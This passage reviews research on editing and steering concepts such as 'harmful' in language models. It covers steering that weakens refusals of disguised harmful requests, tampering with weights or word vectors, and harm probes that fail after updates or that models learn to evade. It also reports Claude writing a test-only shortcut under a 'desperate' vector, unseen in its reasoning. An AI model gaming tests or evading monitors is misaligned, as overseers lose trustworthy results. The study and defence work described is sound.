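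Dong and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT, one fact at a time. The model gave the new fact 99.8% of the time but correctly answered only 18.6% of the questions about its logical consequences. Some of these failures may be due to the test. A question might require the model to infer where someone lives from the university they attended, with the expected answer taken from a public database. If the model places that university in a different city than the database does, it can reason correctly from the edit and still be marked wrong. Dong and colleagues therefore also built versions of the test that either rely on the model's own beliefs or supply the missing fact in the question.

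The paper's remedy is to work out the consequences first and edit those into the model as well. This raised the score on consequences to 58.7% but lowered success on the original edit to 90.0%. The rules for working out consequences came from 3,120 candidates in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and the model was used to select those that hold in general. Wikidata can supply a rule about presidents and spouses, but a hospital would have to write its own list of what follows from calling a report honest.

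Even with such a list, the right consequence can be unclear. If an edit makes two people siblings, they should have the same father, but logic doesn't determine whose father changes. Value words raise the same problem. Suppose the hospital's rules also say that honest staff may work without supervision. After the redefinition, the hospital may want to supervise more people or reword the rule, and the new definition doesn't determine which.

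Edits also spread to facts that should stay the same. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both kinds of ripple around each edit:

wanted ripples = related facts that changed as they should / related facts that should change

unwanted ripples = correct facts that the edit changed / facts that should stay the same

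An edit that moves a footballer to another club may also need to change the player's league, but it should not change the player's nationality. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, edits changed an average of 62.53% of the related facts that should change and 64.74% of those that should stay the same.

Unwanted ripples were more common when the model's keys for the edited fact and its neighbours were similar, as in the earlier example of *harmful* and *harmless*. Wanted ripples were most common at moderate similarity. When the keys were very similar but the new answers had to differ, it could be hard to produce both answers with the edit. These are correlations in naturally occurring facts, so similarity may not be the cause.

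Questions with several steps are harder still. *COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,924 of them, such as where the films *Christine* and *Pacific Heights* were both shot. Before the edit, the answer is Los Angeles. The edit adds San Francisco and New York to the locations of *Christine*. *Pacific Heights* was also shot in San Francisco, so the answer becomes Los Angeles and San Francisco. The score averages how many newly correct places the model adds and how many still-correct places it keeps.

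After a single edit, ROME scored 15% to 24% and MEMIT 19% to 29% on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Small models do poorly on such questions even without edits, so the edit can't explain all of the failure. The scores may also be too high. Cheng and colleagues examined individual answers and found that edited models often repeated the new fact in reply to any related question, including where it didn't belong. These replies received credit whenever the new fact happened to be part of the correct answer.

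An edited model could pass the nurse's question in the same way, by calling every report dishonest. To rule this out, the engineer needs a second report that leaves out nothing important and a third that leaves out only the colour of the curtains. The model should still call both honest. Redefined concepts show low instance change, which suggests that many models would fail at the first step, deciding whether the report is honest.

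### When the written reasoning rejects the edit

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an edit more chances to fail. A common editing test supplies the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether the model predicts each next token. The model writes no reasoning during this test, so the result can't show whether its reasoning would use the edit.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRANE*, let the models write freely instead. They edited facts about pictures in models that process images and text, including Vision-R1, which has 7 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning. Another language model judged the responses, counting a success only if the answer matched the edit and the written reasoning based that answer on the edited fact. With one editing method, the usual test gave a score 99 points higher than this stricter test.

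The table shows results for Vision-R1. The last two columns give the stricter success rate for new photos of the same subject, one for photos compatible with the edited fact and the other for photos that contradict it.

| Method | Replies in the required format | Success, compatible picture | Success, contradictory picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.0% | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| LoRA | 0.0% | 73.4% | 43.2% |
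| Lookup table outside the weights | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Fact in the prompt | 85.5% | 57.2% | 10.8% |

Vision-R1's training rewarded it for marking where its reasoning ends and its answer begins. After fine-tuning or LoRA, no reply had this structure, but the fine-tuned model often still reasoned. Only 27.5% of its replies were garbled or repetitive, and the judge found many that reasoned from the edited fact. In practice, losing the format is a problem for any software that relies on the markers to separate the reasoning from the answer.

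A model that writes out its reasoning can return to the original answer despite an edit. In one example, the picture shows the central library of Mexico's national university, but the edit identifies the institution as Brasenose College, Oxford. In its written reasoning, Vision-R1 identified the library, noted the contradiction and gave the original answer. With the edited fact in the prompt, its success rate fell from 57.2% with compatible pictures to 10.8% with contradictory ones. LLaVA-1.5, which doesn't write out its reasoning, reached 92.3% with contradictory pictures.

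Huang and colleagues conclude that only models that can reason against an edit have this problem, but their own results make this less clear. Qwen2.5-VL, which they describe as having no built-in written reasoning, did worse than Vision-R1, at 23.7% and 6.1%. Calling the library example a failure is also odd, because the model was right about the building. A new definition of *honest* is different, because the hospital decides what the word means in its own rules. But a model might still write that the nurse's report contains no false statement and is therefore honest.

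The lookup table's edits rarely carry over to reworded questions or new photos. It stores the edited fact outside the weights and returns it when a question closely matches the original. In Qwen2.5-VL, it succeeded on 91.2% of the original questions but on 0.2% of reworded ones and 0.3% of those with another photo. LoRA succeeded on more than 90% of both. In Vision-R1, however, the weight-changing methods that worked with a new photo also destroyed the format.

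Reasoning can also undo an edit in a text-only model. Ren and colleagues found that an edit to DeepSeek could produce the right next token, but the model's reasoning then returned to the old fact. Sometimes the model kept its reasoning consistent by inventing a plausible explanation.

The remedy in *CRANE* is to look up the relevant fact when a question arrives and use a model trained beforehand to follow such facts, so individual edits don't change the weights. With contradictory pictures, this model used the edited fact as an intermediate step in 96.9% of multi-step questions but reached the right final answer in only 40.8%.

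Part of the training also rewarded the model for mentioning the edited fact and using a word like *however* or *despite* when it disregarded the picture. Such a reward can teach a model to write the expected explanation whether or not that explanation produced the answer.

### Causes that the written reasoning leaves out

Emotion words provide evidence that a direction can change an answer without appearing in the reasoning. They are closely related to value words. *Desperate*, like *harmful*, carries an evaluation and can influence what a model does next, but it describes someone's state instead of judging an act.

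In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied 171 such words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 stories about a character with that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, then subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral texts vary, so that the result would depend less on features unrelated to emotion.

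The resulting vectors tracked more than the words themselves. In messages that differed only in how much painkiller the user mentioned taking, the reading for *afraid* rose as the dose became dangerous.

Steering with the vectors also changed Claude's choices. The researchers offered Claude pairs of activities from a list of 64 and calculated an Elo score for each activity, as in chess rankings. Adding the *blissful* vector while Claude processed an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding the *hostile* vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point rise means that Claude would choose an activity about 77% of the time instead of half the time. The steering was strong, as the added vectors were half the typical length of the activations.

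The experiment on cheating used programming tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a task in which Claude had to add up lists of numbers within an impossible time limit. After several failures, Claude identified a mathematical property that all the test lists shared, and used it to write a shortcut that passed the tests but wouldn't work for other lists. The reading for *desperate* rose with each failure, peaked when Claude considered the shortcut, and fell after the tests passed.

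A rising reading could be a by-product of failure, so the researchers steered the model on a set of similar tasks. Adding the *calm* vector reduced cheating. Subtracting it increased cheating, and the written reasoning then contained outbursts in capital letters. Adding the *desperate* vector increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning was composed and methodical, with no sign of emotion.

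The calm tone is surprising because the *desperate* vector directly raises the scores of tokens such as *desperate* and *urgent* when the researchers pass it through the model's output table. Someone who read only the reasoning could have seen the shortcut but not what made Claude more likely to take it.

This doesn't establish that Claude concealed its motives. The researchers added the vector from outside, and a model may be unable to detect or report such a change. The vector may also represent something broader than desperation, such as having few options left, which a person could also describe calmly. In either case, an edit can influence an answer without appearing in the model's explanation, which is a practical problem for anyone editing a model.

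If a steered or edited model sends the nurse's report back and writes that the reason is the missing hour, the engineer can test that explanation by adding the hour and asking again. If the model still sends the report back, the omission didn't determine its answer.

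## How edits made for other purposes weaken safety

Suppose the hospital's record system can read the model's answers only in a fixed data format, which the model doesn't always use. The engineer steers the model towards structured output. Although this aim has nothing to do with safety, the steered model may also start to answer harmful requests it used to refuse, which would be an accidental loss of safety.

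To test whether an edit has weakened a model's safety, researchers give the model the same harmful requests before and after the edit and have another model judge the replies. The share of requests that receive a harmful reply is the rate of harmful compliance. They often repeat the test with requests disguised to get past the safeguards, because a model that refuses a plain request may still answer a disguised one.

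### Steering towards compliance or a data format

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested an edit almost identical to the engineer's. They computed one direction from 400 questions, each with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a common data format. They computed a second direction, for compliance, from 100 harmless instructions, each paired once with the opening of a helpful reply and once with the opening of a refusal. Steering towards JSON raised Llama-2-7B's share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%, and steering towards compliance lowered Gemma-7B's refusal rate on harmless requests from 18% to 1%.

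Both edits also raised harmful compliance in all three models tested, on 400 plain requests from a test called HarmBench. Steering towards compliance raised it from 2% to 38.5% in Llama-3-8B, and steering towards JSON raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama-2-7B. The compliance result is less surprising, because the compliance direction is a refusal direction with its sign reversed, and none of the examples showed a request that the model should refuse. The JSON direction has no obvious link to refusal.

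The size of the JSON effect depends on the test and the judge. On SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, JSON steering lowered the refusal rate by 2 to 15 percentage points according to one judge and by 3 to 5 according to another. For the unedited Llama-3-8B, the first judge counted 25% of responses as refusals and the second counted 86%.

Llama-2-7B already complied with 77% of disguised harmful requests before steering, which left little room for an increase. JSON steering raised this to 88.75% and compliance steering to 95%. Steering raised compliance less with two weaker kinds of disguise, in tests on only 50 requests. With one of these, JSON steering raised compliance from 10% to 14%, a difference of two requests.

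Xiong and colleagues suggest that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply. They compared the next-token probabilities of steered and unsteered models and found the largest differences in the first few tokens. If a reply opens with a curly bracket instead of an apology, the model tends to continue from there rather than refuse.

They also suggest that steering changes how the model represents the request. If the steering vector points partly against the model's harm direction, adding it may move a harmful request to the harmless side. In a two-dimensional plot of Llama-3-8B's activations, 60.8% of harmful requests crossed the line dividing harmful from harmless under compliance steering, and 58.2% did under JSON steering. The plot can distort distances, and the researchers treat it as an illustration. JSON steering lowered the same model's refusals on SorryBench by only 2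 or 3 points, so crossing the line can't be enough to make the model comply.

### Nine traits in six models

A month later, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) reported a broader audit in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards and away from nine traits, including flattery, openness and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They measured the models' compliance with harmful requests from a test called JailbreakBench.

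Steering typically changed harmful compliance by less than 15 points on plain requests. The average change over all traits and steering strengths was between 1.5 and 4.2 points, depending on the model. Steering had much larger effects on disguised requests, raising harmful compliance by up to 57 points and lowering it by up to 50.

The audit's most striking example is Qwen2.5-14B, where steering towards "self-awareness" raised harmful compliance from 4% to 42% on plain requests, and to 80% when the researchers also disguised the requests. The 38-point rise on plain requests is far from typical, since the average change for this model was 3.3 points. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) later steered the same model towards self-awareness and two other traits, using a different judge. At the highest strength, harmful compliance on plain requests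 rose by an average of 5.2 points across the three traits. Even if the other two traits had no effect, self-awareness would have raised compliance by about 16 points, well short of the audit's 38.

It is hard to predict from a trait's name how steering towards it will affect safety. Steering towards flattery or openness generally increased compliance with harmful requests, as one might expect. But steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights reduced it, while sharply increasing refusals of harmless requests. Steering in the opposite direction roughly reversed these effects, so steering a model away from opposition to LGBTQ rights to make it less prejudiced could also make it easier to misuse.

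Ordinary ability tests would not reliably reveal the problem. In Qwen2.5-32B, the score on the general-knowledge test MMLU changed by at most 1.5 points for the three traits checked. However, Llama-2-7B's score changed by up to 8.5 points, and Gemma-7B scored 22% with or without steering, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues are therefore too generous in describing abilities as virtually unchanged in all the models.

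### Fewer needless refusals, weaker safeguards

The hospital's original problem was that its model refused legitimate questions about overdoses. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied edits against this kind of excessive refusal. A typical request in their study asks how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They distinguish three ways in which such an edit can be specific, meaning that it changes only what it should:

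- **General specificity:** the model keeps its unrelated abilities, such as fluency, general knowledge and mathematics.
- **Control specificity:** the model keeps closely related properties that should stay the same. Here, it still refuses requests that really are harmful.
- **Robust specificity:** the model keeps those related properties under new conditions, such as when someone disguises a harmful request.

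Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For the robustness test, they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 disguises. The table gives results for two of the methods in Llama-3.1-8B. The second method, partial orthogonalization, computes a direction for needless refusals and removes its overlap with the direction for justified refusals. It then ablates the remaining direction from the activations.

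| Measure | Before steering | Difference of means | Partial orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests that sound harmful, answered | 84% | 92% | 93% |
| MMLU questions answered correctly | 55% | 48% | 54% |
| Safety score on plain harmful requests | 97% | 93% | 94% |
| Safety score on disguised harmful requests | 55% | 27% | 30% |

The safety score on disguised requests fell by 5 to 30 points across all methods and models. On plain harmful requests, most changes were not statistically significant, although a few methods lowered the score by 7 to 10 points in the Llama models. The edits also mostly preserved general abilities. The main exception was a method that lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 29 points.

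The researchers chose the steering strength that made the model answer the most harmless requests and the fewest plain harmful ones, which helps explain this pattern. Their search protected refusals of plain harmful requests but did nothing to protect refusals of disguised ones. Goyal and Daumé also found that the activations for disguised harmful requests lay close to those for harmless requests, so an edit that makes the model more willing to answer in that region of activation space affects both.

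The researchers had included examples of justified refusals when computing the vectors, but leaving these out gave similar results. If the hospital's engineer tested only pharmacists' questions and plain harmful requests, the edit could look successful and still leave the model much easier to misuse.

### Does overlap with refusal cause the damage?

Li and colleagues explain the loss of safety by the angle between a steering vector and the refusal direction. Their argument has four steps:

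1. A model's refusals depend on the reading along a particular direction in its activations.
2. A steering vector that points partly against this direction lowers the reading.
3. If this causes the damage, vectors that point against refusal more strongly should do more damage, and removing the overlap should reduce it.
4. Both predictions hold, so the overlap causes at least part of the damage.

The evidence for the first prediction is strong. On plain requests, the correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on harmful compliance was between −0.78 and −0.96 in all six models. On requests disguised in one particular way, it was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five models but 0.15 in the smallest model. Each correlation was calculated from only nine traits.

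To test the second prediction, the researchers subtracted the overlap from the steering vector before using it:

v' = v − (v·r)r

Here r is the unit-length refusal direction. Removing the overlap with r reduced the average change in harmful compliance by 11% to 25%, depending on the model, which supports a causal role for the overlap. But at least three quarters of the change remained, so the cosine may predict damage so well partly because it correlates with some other cause. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, or that later layers may reintroduce the part they removed. Partial orthogonalization also removes an overlap with refusal, but it still lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety on disguised requests by 25 points.

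Ong and colleagues challenge the first prediction. They used their cross-effect matrix to check whether a vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicted its effect on refusal. The overlap account requires a positive correlation here, because higher values of the measure mean more refusal. The correlations in the three models were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, and the upper ends of their 95% confidence intervals were 0.06, 0.15 and 0.19. These results rule out a moderate positive correlation but not a weak one.

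Neither differences between models nor disguised requests can explain the conflict. Both studies include Qwen2.5-7B, and in that model Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 on harmful requests that were not disguised.

A more likely explanation is that the studies measured different things. Li and colleagues counted harmful replies to harmful requests. Ong and colleagues rated how strictly a model refused and averaged the ratings over all their prompts, only a sixth of which were borderline harmful. A model has no reason to refuse a request for help with a broken program, however steering changes the refusal direction.

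The studies also used different steering vectors. Ong and colleagues steered many everyday behaviours, such as using analogies, and their steering was fairly weak. If few of these vectors overlapped much with the refusal direction, the correlation could be weak even though a large overlap does damage. The studies also computed the refusal direction differently. Li and colleagues tested several candidates and kept the one that controlled refusals best.

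Both sets of measurements can therefore be right, but neither shows that a vector is safe if it has a low cosine with refusal. Ong and colleagues found no relationship that would justify this check, and in their audit, Li and colleagues found that most of the effect remained after they set the cosine to zero. Testing the vectors from both studies on the same harmful requests would show how much of the disagreement comes from the vectors and how much from the tests.

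### Removing the part that does the damage

If the usual refusal direction accounts for only part of the damage, another direction may account for more. Li and Kasneci searched for one using the same subtraction, v − (v·r)r, but learned r from examples. Removing r should make the model at least as likely to refuse harmful requests as it was before steering. It must also preserve the steering's intended effect and avoid extra refusals of harmless requests. When a candidate violates either of these two conditions, the search gives that condition more weight.

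For example, if v = (3, 4) and the learned direction is (0, 1), the edited vector is (3, 0). If the intended trait depends only on the first number and the loss of safety only on the second, this keeps the trait and prevents the loss of safety. In real vectors, the two effects may not be fully separable.

The researchers tested three traits: self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The table averages harmful compliance over these traits and seven versions of the requests, one plain and six disguised. The search had not used three of the disguises.

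| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the usual refusal direction undid 13%, 45% and 15% of the increase in the three models. Removing the learned direction undid almost all of it in Llama and more than all of it in the Qwen models. These results support the idea that one component of a steering vector causes most of the damage, but that component is not simply the usual refusal direction.

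The edited vector made the Qwen models safer than they were without steering. The search rewards any increase in refusals of harmful requests, even beyond the original level.

The intended traits kept 88% to 113% of their original strength on average. Li and Kasneci interpret the gains above 100% as a sign that the two components partly compete. Their general formula also stretches the edited vector back to its original length, which would turn (3, 0) into (5, 0) and could strengthen a trait by itself. On a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, refusals rose by at most 3.2 points compared with no steering when the two conditions were applied. Without them, needless refusals in Llama rose by 50 points for the one trait tested.

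Xiong and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, computing a new compliance direction from 50 harmless instructions with helpful replies and 50 harmful requests with refusals. In Llama-3-8B, replacing the original direction with the new one cut harmful compliance from 36% to 5% on plain requests and from 93% to 76% on disguised ones. Without steering, the rates in this comparison were 4% and 73%. Goyal and Daumé had also included refusals of harmful requests among their examples and still found large losses on disguised requests, so this remedy may not work for other models and steering methods.

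### From insecure code to harmful answers

An edit can also have a narrow aim that is questionable in itself. Someone preparing a security course might want a model to write code with weaknesses for students to find, but not to give harmful answers about anything else. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave broadly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

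Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether steering can also cause emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same programming requests, and averaged the difference in their activations to get a steering vector. They added this vector to the original model and gave it two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. They counted only replies that were both harmful and coherent.

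| Model and test | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, HEx-PHI | 0.0% | 28.7% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, StrongREJECT | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 8.0% | 34.0% |

In Qwen3.5-27B, harmful replies appeared in all 16 subject categories of the two tests. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips also raised the rate of harmful replies. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the increase was not simply a result of adding a vector derived from fine-tuning.

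Steering produced more harmful replies than fine-tuning in all six models tested. The replies also contained less unrequested code. On StrongREJECT, Qwen3.5-27B scored 11 out of 100 for unrequested code after steering and 40 after fine-tuning. But the researchers added the vector at several times its original size, which may explain part of steering's greater effect. In one experiment, very strong steering brought the rate of harmful replies back to 0% because only 4 of 313 replies were still coherent, so a low rate can mean that a model is broken rather than safe.

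It is also unclear how much of this effect is emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues note that a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse direct harmful requests while giving disturbing answers to open-ended questions. Their main tests are harmful requests, so a model that had only become less likely to refuse in general could get the same scores. Open-ended questions, such as ones about power or human welfare, would better test whether the model's values had changed more broadly.

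### Unsafe answers after changes to the weights

Changing a model's weights by fine-tuning it for a narrow task can also raise harmful compliance, though the results in the table are inconsistent. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful compliance fell slightly on one test and rose on the other. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards.

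Fine-tuning usually changes many more weights than an edit with ROME. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (Banerjee, 2025) examines the safety of more targeted changes by editing different layers of Llama-2-7B and comparing the shares of harmful responses in seven subject areas, including public health, banking and cyber security. Comparing subjects is useful because an edit might weaken refusals in one but not in another.

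A directional ablation written into the weights has the same effects as the steering version, including on harmful compliance. Results for added vectors, which include most of the audit results, don't automatically carry over to weight edits, because adding a vector has no exact equivalent in a weight matrix.

Huang and colleagues found that a single moral edit can change many of a model's other moral answers, so such edits need particular care. Their study did not measure compliance with harmful requests, which could change separately. If the hospital's engineer rewrites the definition of *harmful* in the weights, the model may pass every test of general ability and still need testing with harmful requests, both plain and disguised.

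## Tampering with value words and detecting it

Suppose the hospital downloads a newer copy of its model from a public website, and someone has altered that copy so it no longer treats requests for help with a poisoning as harmful. This is tampering, which means changing a model's internals without the consent of those responsible for it, usually to weaken its safeguards. The change may be technically the same as one the hospital's engineer would make, but the hospital doesn't know about it.

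### What each kind of edit requires and leaves behind

| Edit | Access needed | How long it lasts | What a comparison of model files shows | What ordinary tests show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New definition in the prompt | The standing instructions | Until someone removes it | Nothing | Nothing, if they run without those instructions |
| New word vector | The model file | In every copy, until someone reverses it | A few changed rows in a table | Little, unless they involve that word |
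| Activation steering | The software that runs the model | While the altered software runs | Nothing | Nothing, if they run on other software |
| Weight edit | The model file | In every copy, until someone reverses it | One or more changed matrices | Often little, if they measure general ability |

A change to a shared model file is the hardest kind to recall. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report, which notes that nobody can withdraw every copy of a model once its weights are public. Changes made through prompts or steering don't show up in the file, so the hospital also has to check its standing instructions and software.

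Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Embedding Poisoning* that altering the word vectors of open models can weaken their refusals. They warn that security scans on public model platforms often miss this tampering, and call for integrity checks that cover the word vectors.

The simplest check on a file is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one number in the file does. The hospital needs a trusted fingerprint from the developer to compare it with. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, since compressing a model for cheaper hardware also changes its file. If the hospital also has the developer's file, it can subtract one set of weights from the other. A single ROME edit would be easy to see, because only one matrix differs and the difference is one column multiplied by one row. After ordinary fine-tuning, many matrices may differ, and the comparison alone doesn't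 show which differences affect the meaning of *harmful*.

### Finding and reversing a weight edit without the original

The hospital may have no trusted original model for comparison. In that case, early detection methods required someone to supply a list of suspect facts. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the safety risks of editing, simple classifiers could use a model's activations and output probabilities to separate edited facts from unedited ones, though they worked less well for some editing methods.

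Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, instead worked from the edited weights alone. To trace an edit, they inserted 600 edited matrices into a model one at a time, always with the same five meaningless tokens as input. They trained other weights in the model to produce each edit's new answer, such as *Glasgow* for the headquarters of the Greek army. Given matrices from ROME edits not used in training, the model produced the new answer in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the model tested. The method assumes that the defender already knows which matrix was edited.

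To reverse an edit, they used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components ordered by strength:

W' = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component is a column u multiplied by a row vᵀ, scaled by a strength σ. ROME's update has the same form and is often strong, so the first few components may contain much of it. The defender removes these and keeps the rest.

In the earlier ROME example, the edited matrix, [1, 0; 1, 5], has components with strengths of about 5.1 and 0.98. The row of the stronger component points almost the same way as the row of the update (cosine 0.999). Without that component, the matrix turns the key for *harmful*, (1, 1), into about (0.76, −0.03). The edited value (1, 6) is gone, but the original value (1, 1) hasn't fully returned, because the removed component also contained part of the original matrix. In a matrix with thousands of components, removing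 a few should do less damage.

The table shows the best results for ROME edits.

| Model | Components removed | Original answer returned | New answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 62.9% | 27.4% |

A defender who doesn't know the original answers can't find the best number of components this way, but the exact number isn't critical because the results changed little between 10 and 15. In Llama 3, the reversed models did about as well as the edited ones on six language tests.

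The same procedure gives a weak sign that someone has edited a matrix. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 components and counted how many different continuations the model gave for each of 100 unrelated texts. In Llama 3, the average was 1.36 with unedited weights and 1.84 with edited weights. In GPT-J, it was 1.37 with unedited weights and 2.46 with edited weights. These averages don't show how often a defender would correctly classify a single file as edited or unedited.

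In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that different edits depend on some of the same weights. They trained one mask that switches off a fixed subset of the edited weights. It reversed 80% of the ROME and MEMIT edits used to train it and over 70% of new ones. When they applied the mask during editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that these methods suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it, which would also explain why edits often fail to carry over to related facts.

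If redefinitions work the same way, the old meaning of *harmful* might be recoverable after tampering. But these experiments mostly used facts with short answers, such as a city or an employer, whereas a new definition of *harmful* has no single answer to trace.

### Using the model's own judgment of harm as a guard

A hospital that can't inspect the weights can still monitor what the model does. Zhao and colleagues propose a safeguard called Latent Guard, which checks whether the activations at the last token of a request are closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. They suggest that the system could, for example, cut off the model's reply when the guard detects an unsafe request.

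Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify requests. They report that on harmful requests whose persuasive wording had led Qwen2 to comply, Latent Guard was 75% accurate and Llama Guard 3 was 17.8% accurate. The two were closer on other kinds of request. Latent Guard also kept working after a model was retrained to accept harmful requests, because such retraining hardly changes the internal signal of harm that the guard uses.

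Latent Guard could fail if a tamperer has changed the representation it depends on. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average harmful text had a harm score of 6.4 and the average harmless one 1.4, so a guard could flag any score above 3.9. If an edit reduces every score to 0, the guard flags nothing. The retraining test doesn't show whether Latent Guard would still work after such an edit, because the retraining was meant to change the model's replies, not its representation of harm. A well-meant redefinition of *harmful* could also cause the guard to make errors.

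Even routine updates to a model can make probes, which are simple classifiers trained on its activations, less reliable. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), Duan updated two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, in 12 ways and left their probes unchanged. For harmfulness probes, AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one) fell by at least 0.05 in 35.87% of cases. Across all four kinds of probe tested, such drops were rare after compression (at most 3.33% of cases) but common after fine-tuning (43% to 54%).

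This result is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information about harm had usually survived but moved to a different direction. The choice of examples may also matter. Duan's "refusal-compliance" probe had large drops in only 7.94% of cases, although its training data also contrasted unsafe requests with safe ones.

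A guard can also fail while its AUC hardly changes. Suppose harmless requests score from 1 to 4, harmful ones score from 5 to 8, and the guard flags anything above 4.5. If an update adds 1 to every score, every harmful request still scores higher than every harmless one, so AUC stays at 1. But the guard now flags harmless requests that used to score above 3.5.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how 16 public model updates affected guardrail probes that were left unchanged. Before each update, they set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless requests. In the worst case, the update raised that rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their main comparisons. Resetting the threshold with stored harmless requests restored the intended rate. However, tampering with 1% of those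 stored requests could leave a probe that flagged at most 1.7% of harmful requests, so they need protection too.

Shire and Kim also tested hostile updates, each aimed at one of three kinds of harm. For one kind, the guard detected fewer harmful requests after the update in three of five runs, and two checks that need no new labels missed this. A set of labelled harmful requests covering all three kinds revealed every case, but the researchers added this check after the main experiment.

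Retraining the guard after each update partly answers the objection. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models against a fixed harmfulness probe, and the models' activations shifted so that the probe no longer worked. They also trained a model against a probe that they kept updating, then scored one of its replies with a newly fitted probe. The model had turned a harmful request into a harmless dessert recipe, but the new probe still gave the token *bomb* its highest score. The model may still have represented the original harm, or the probe may only have responded to the word.

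Retraining can't restore information that an edit has removed completely. A separate guard such as Llama Guard 3 has its own weights, so tampering with the hospital's model doesn't change it. Llama Guard 3 did much worse on persuasive requests, but the two guards have different weaknesses, which is a reason to use both.

### Training refusal and harm recognition together

Latent Guard adds a check outside the model's normal process of answering. *HARC*, published in July 2026, instead describes a way to train a model to refuse when it recognises harm. It reports that some disguised requests weakened the model's refusal signal, some its harm signal and some both. The harm signal often returned after the model had started writing its harmful reply, too late to stop it.

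The training therefore strengthens both signals. For a harmful request, part of the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

loss = max(0, 0.5 − p(harm)) + max(0, 0.5 − p(refusal))

Here p(harm) is the cosine between the harm direction and the activations at the end of the request, and p(refusal) is the cosine between the refusal direction and the activations at the end of the prompt. If p(harm) is 0.6 and p(refusal) is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, so training strengthens the refusal signal. For harmless requests, the loss penalises both signals. Similar penalties apply to the first 32 tokens of the reply. Further terms train the model to write refusals and to keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

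The table shows the results before and after training. The harm score is a judge model's average rating of replies to four kinds of disguised request, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Model | Harm score | Needless refusals on XSTest | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 0.668 → 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 0.714 → 0.717 |
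| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 0.793 → 0.795 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 0.798 → 0.785 |

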